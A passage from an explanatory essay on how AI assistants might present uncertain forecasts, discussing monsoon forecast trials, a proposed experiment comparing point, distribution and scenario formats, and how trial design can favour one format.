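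The study is also a flawed comparison of formats because every arrival pattern had a different mean, so a rational participant who saw only the mean could work out the whole distribution. The three heater situations avoid this problem because they all have the same mean.

The method can also separate two kinds of mistake. A buyer who orders 1,300 in all three situations has failed to tell them apart, and a better explanation of the forecast would help. A buyer who orders 900, 1,100 and 1,300 has noticed the differences but orders too little each time, and needs help turning the forecast into an order. LeClerc's students, who read the odds but set their threshold for salting far too high, probably needed the second kind of help.

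### Counting changed decisions

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true odds exactly. Aitken and colleagues faced this problem when they made forecasts for a programme run by India's Ministry of Agriculture, which in 2025 sent 38 million farmers weekly probabilities of when the monsoon rains would begin. They blended AI weather models with historical rainfall records.

They show that a single-season trial generally cannot measure the value of such forecasts. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, farmers pay for precautions, and no flood comes. A comparison with farmers who received no forecast would show only the cost of the precautions, however many farmers took part. The researchers would have to repeat the trial over many years and regions. Income is also the wrong measure for farmers who dislike risk, as in the insurance example.

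Aitken and colleagues propose counting how many farmers change a decision because of the forecast. They prove that at least as many farmers benefit on average as one would expect to change a decision in any one season. Farmers who switch expect to do better, and if the forecast's probabilities are calibrated, they are right on average. Farmers who don't switch this year may still benefit in a year with a different forecast. They also prove that if researchers can observe all the relevant choices, a test for changed decisions is at least as good at detecting a benefit as a test for changed payoffs.

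The results depend on several assumptions:

- The forecast is calibrated.
- Farmers understand it.
- It already includes everything that farmers assume the forecaster knows.
- Each farmer has a single best choice, so nobody switches between equally good options for no reason.

The third assumption is hard to meet. For one region, historical records alone gave a 9% chance that the rains would begin in the week after 26 June. If the rains had not started by that date, which any farmer could see, the chance was 42%. A farmer who then trusted the 9% would have been worse informed than before receiving it. Aitken and colleagues found that the AI weather models on their own did not beat this updated record more than about a week ahead, which is why the programme used the blend.

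These are theorems, and the paper doesn't report how many Indian farmers changed their plans. The theorems are a poor basis for comparing formats because they assume that people understand what they read, which is one of the things a comparison has to test. A confusing format can change many decisions for the worse, as the optimistic and pessimistic stories did with the business students' production plans.

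### A trial of the four formats

No published trial seems to have randomly varied whether an AI assistant answers with point forecasts, distributions, scenarios or a combination. Gong and colleagues compared forecasts with scenarios, but in a fishery model and without an AI assistant.

Several recent experiments come close to testing this. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) had people in Korea choose a pension portfolio, see an AI's recommendation and revise their choice. It randomly varied whether the recommendation was aggressive or conservative and whether it came with a written rationale. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested what happens when an AI sometimes declines to advise on personal finances. Neither varied how the AI described an uncertain future.

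A trial that did so could have five steps:

1. **Recruit people who make such decisions at work**, such as retail buyers and public planners.
2. **Write about twenty cases with known odds.** Some should have the same mean but different spreads. In others the assistant should have missed something that the participant knows, such as the closure of the shop across the road.
3. **Produce one forecast per case and present it in four ways.** The point group sees "expected demand: 1,040". The distribution group sees the probability of each level of demand, and the scenario group sees the three winters with their causes and early signs. The combined group sees the winters with their probabilities. Each participant sees only one format throughout, because someone who has seen probabilities may carry the habit into the next case.
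4. **Ask for an order before and after the assistant's answer**, along with a range for demand. A smaller group should give only a final order, in case the first answer influences the second. Another group should receive no advice.
5. **Pay participants according to expected profit.** They need to know the costs and how the researchers will score them. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions with AI assistance, and only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best choice.

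The test's payments must reward good decisions enough to make the forecast worth reading. In the bus experiment, looking at the display could have raised a rational participant's total pay by only 2% to 7%.

Using one forecast for all four groups keeps differences in accuracy from affecting the comparison. The researchers would also have to control for content and length. If only the combined answer mentions the 15% threshold for the extra heaters, any advantage it shows may come from the threshold rather than the format. Longer answers may also be more persuasive, as they were in the debating experiments, so the scenarios should not be much longer than the distribution.

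No single measure would be fair to all four formats, so the trial needs several:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Expected payoff | Average profit of the order under the true odds, as a share of the value available |
| Regret | Gap between the order's profit and the best possible profit in each future, including futures the assistant left out |
| Calibration of confidence | How often the participant's 80% range for demand contains the outcome, averaged over the true odds |
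| Options considered | Number of different plans the participant examined, including ones not on the list, such as reserving heaters |
| Reliance on wrong advice | How often participants follow the assistant when their own information shows that it is wrong |

The last measure makes sense only if participants have a way to notice the error. If they don't, following the advice is reasonable even when it turns out badly. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a common measure of reliance, the share of correct final answers among cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. That share depends on both how often people follow the AI and how well they can tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two. For example, a format could make retailers follow the assistant less often without making them any better at spotting its mistakes.

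Experienced buyers also have knowledge of their own. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an AI's prediction could add to the information already reflected in a person's decisions. In its experiment, predictions improved decisions more when they contained more of the information people lacked. Researchers comparing formats should calculate this before recruiting anyone, since buyers who already know the odds would gain little from any format. They should also calculate what the assistant would earn if it placed the orders itself, because a review cited in the paper found that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

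Four formats make six pairs to compare, and testing them all requires a stricter significance level. At that level, if 50% of one group and 35% of another order 1,800, as assumed earlier, each group needs about 260 people, or a little over 1,000 in total. That is feasible, since Friedman and colleagues recruited 407 officials at two military colleges.

### Design choices that favour one format

Researchers running such a trial would unintentionally favour distributions if they scored only the accuracy of participants' forecasts, because distributions state the odds directly. A group that sees scenarios might estimate demand badly and still think of reserving 800 heaters, which would beat every plain order.

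Scoring decisions only on robustness would favour scenarios. It would reward a retailer who always orders 600 heaters and gives up $26,000 on average. Gong and colleagues' fishery task had some of this bias because they designed it around a robust strategy.

The results will also depend on the costs and choices in the test cases. At a price of $30 per heater, the costs are balanced and a point forecast of the median is enough, so a trial that used only such cases would show no benefit from probabilities. If participants could only pick from a fixed menu of orders, the trial would miss any benefit that scenarios have in prompting new ideas. The trial should therefore include cases with lopsided costs, cases with balanced costs, and cases in which participants can propose their own plans. It should report the results for each kind separately, since an average would depend on how many of each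 it included.

Asking participants which format they prefer would not show which one leads to better decisions. The business students gave high ratings to the scenarios that made their forecasts worse. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity, some after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 and others after discussing it with another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

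What participants think about is still worth recording. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which people made choices either with no prediction or after learning that an AI or a human expert had predicted what they would do. If trust in a predictor narrows the futures people consider, a single number from an assistant may do so more than a set of scenarios would. The trial could test this by asking participants, before they order, to list what could go wrong.

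The hardest bias to remove comes from using known odds. Scenario planners recommend their method for situations where nobody knows the probabilities, so a trial in which the assistant states the true ones leaves out those situations. In some cases, the designers could withhold the odds from the assistant and give it only the partial information a real adviser would have. The assistant's probabilities would then be as unreliable as they often are in practice, but the designers, who know the odds, could still score every choice by its expected payoff. The replayable strategy game would suit such cases.
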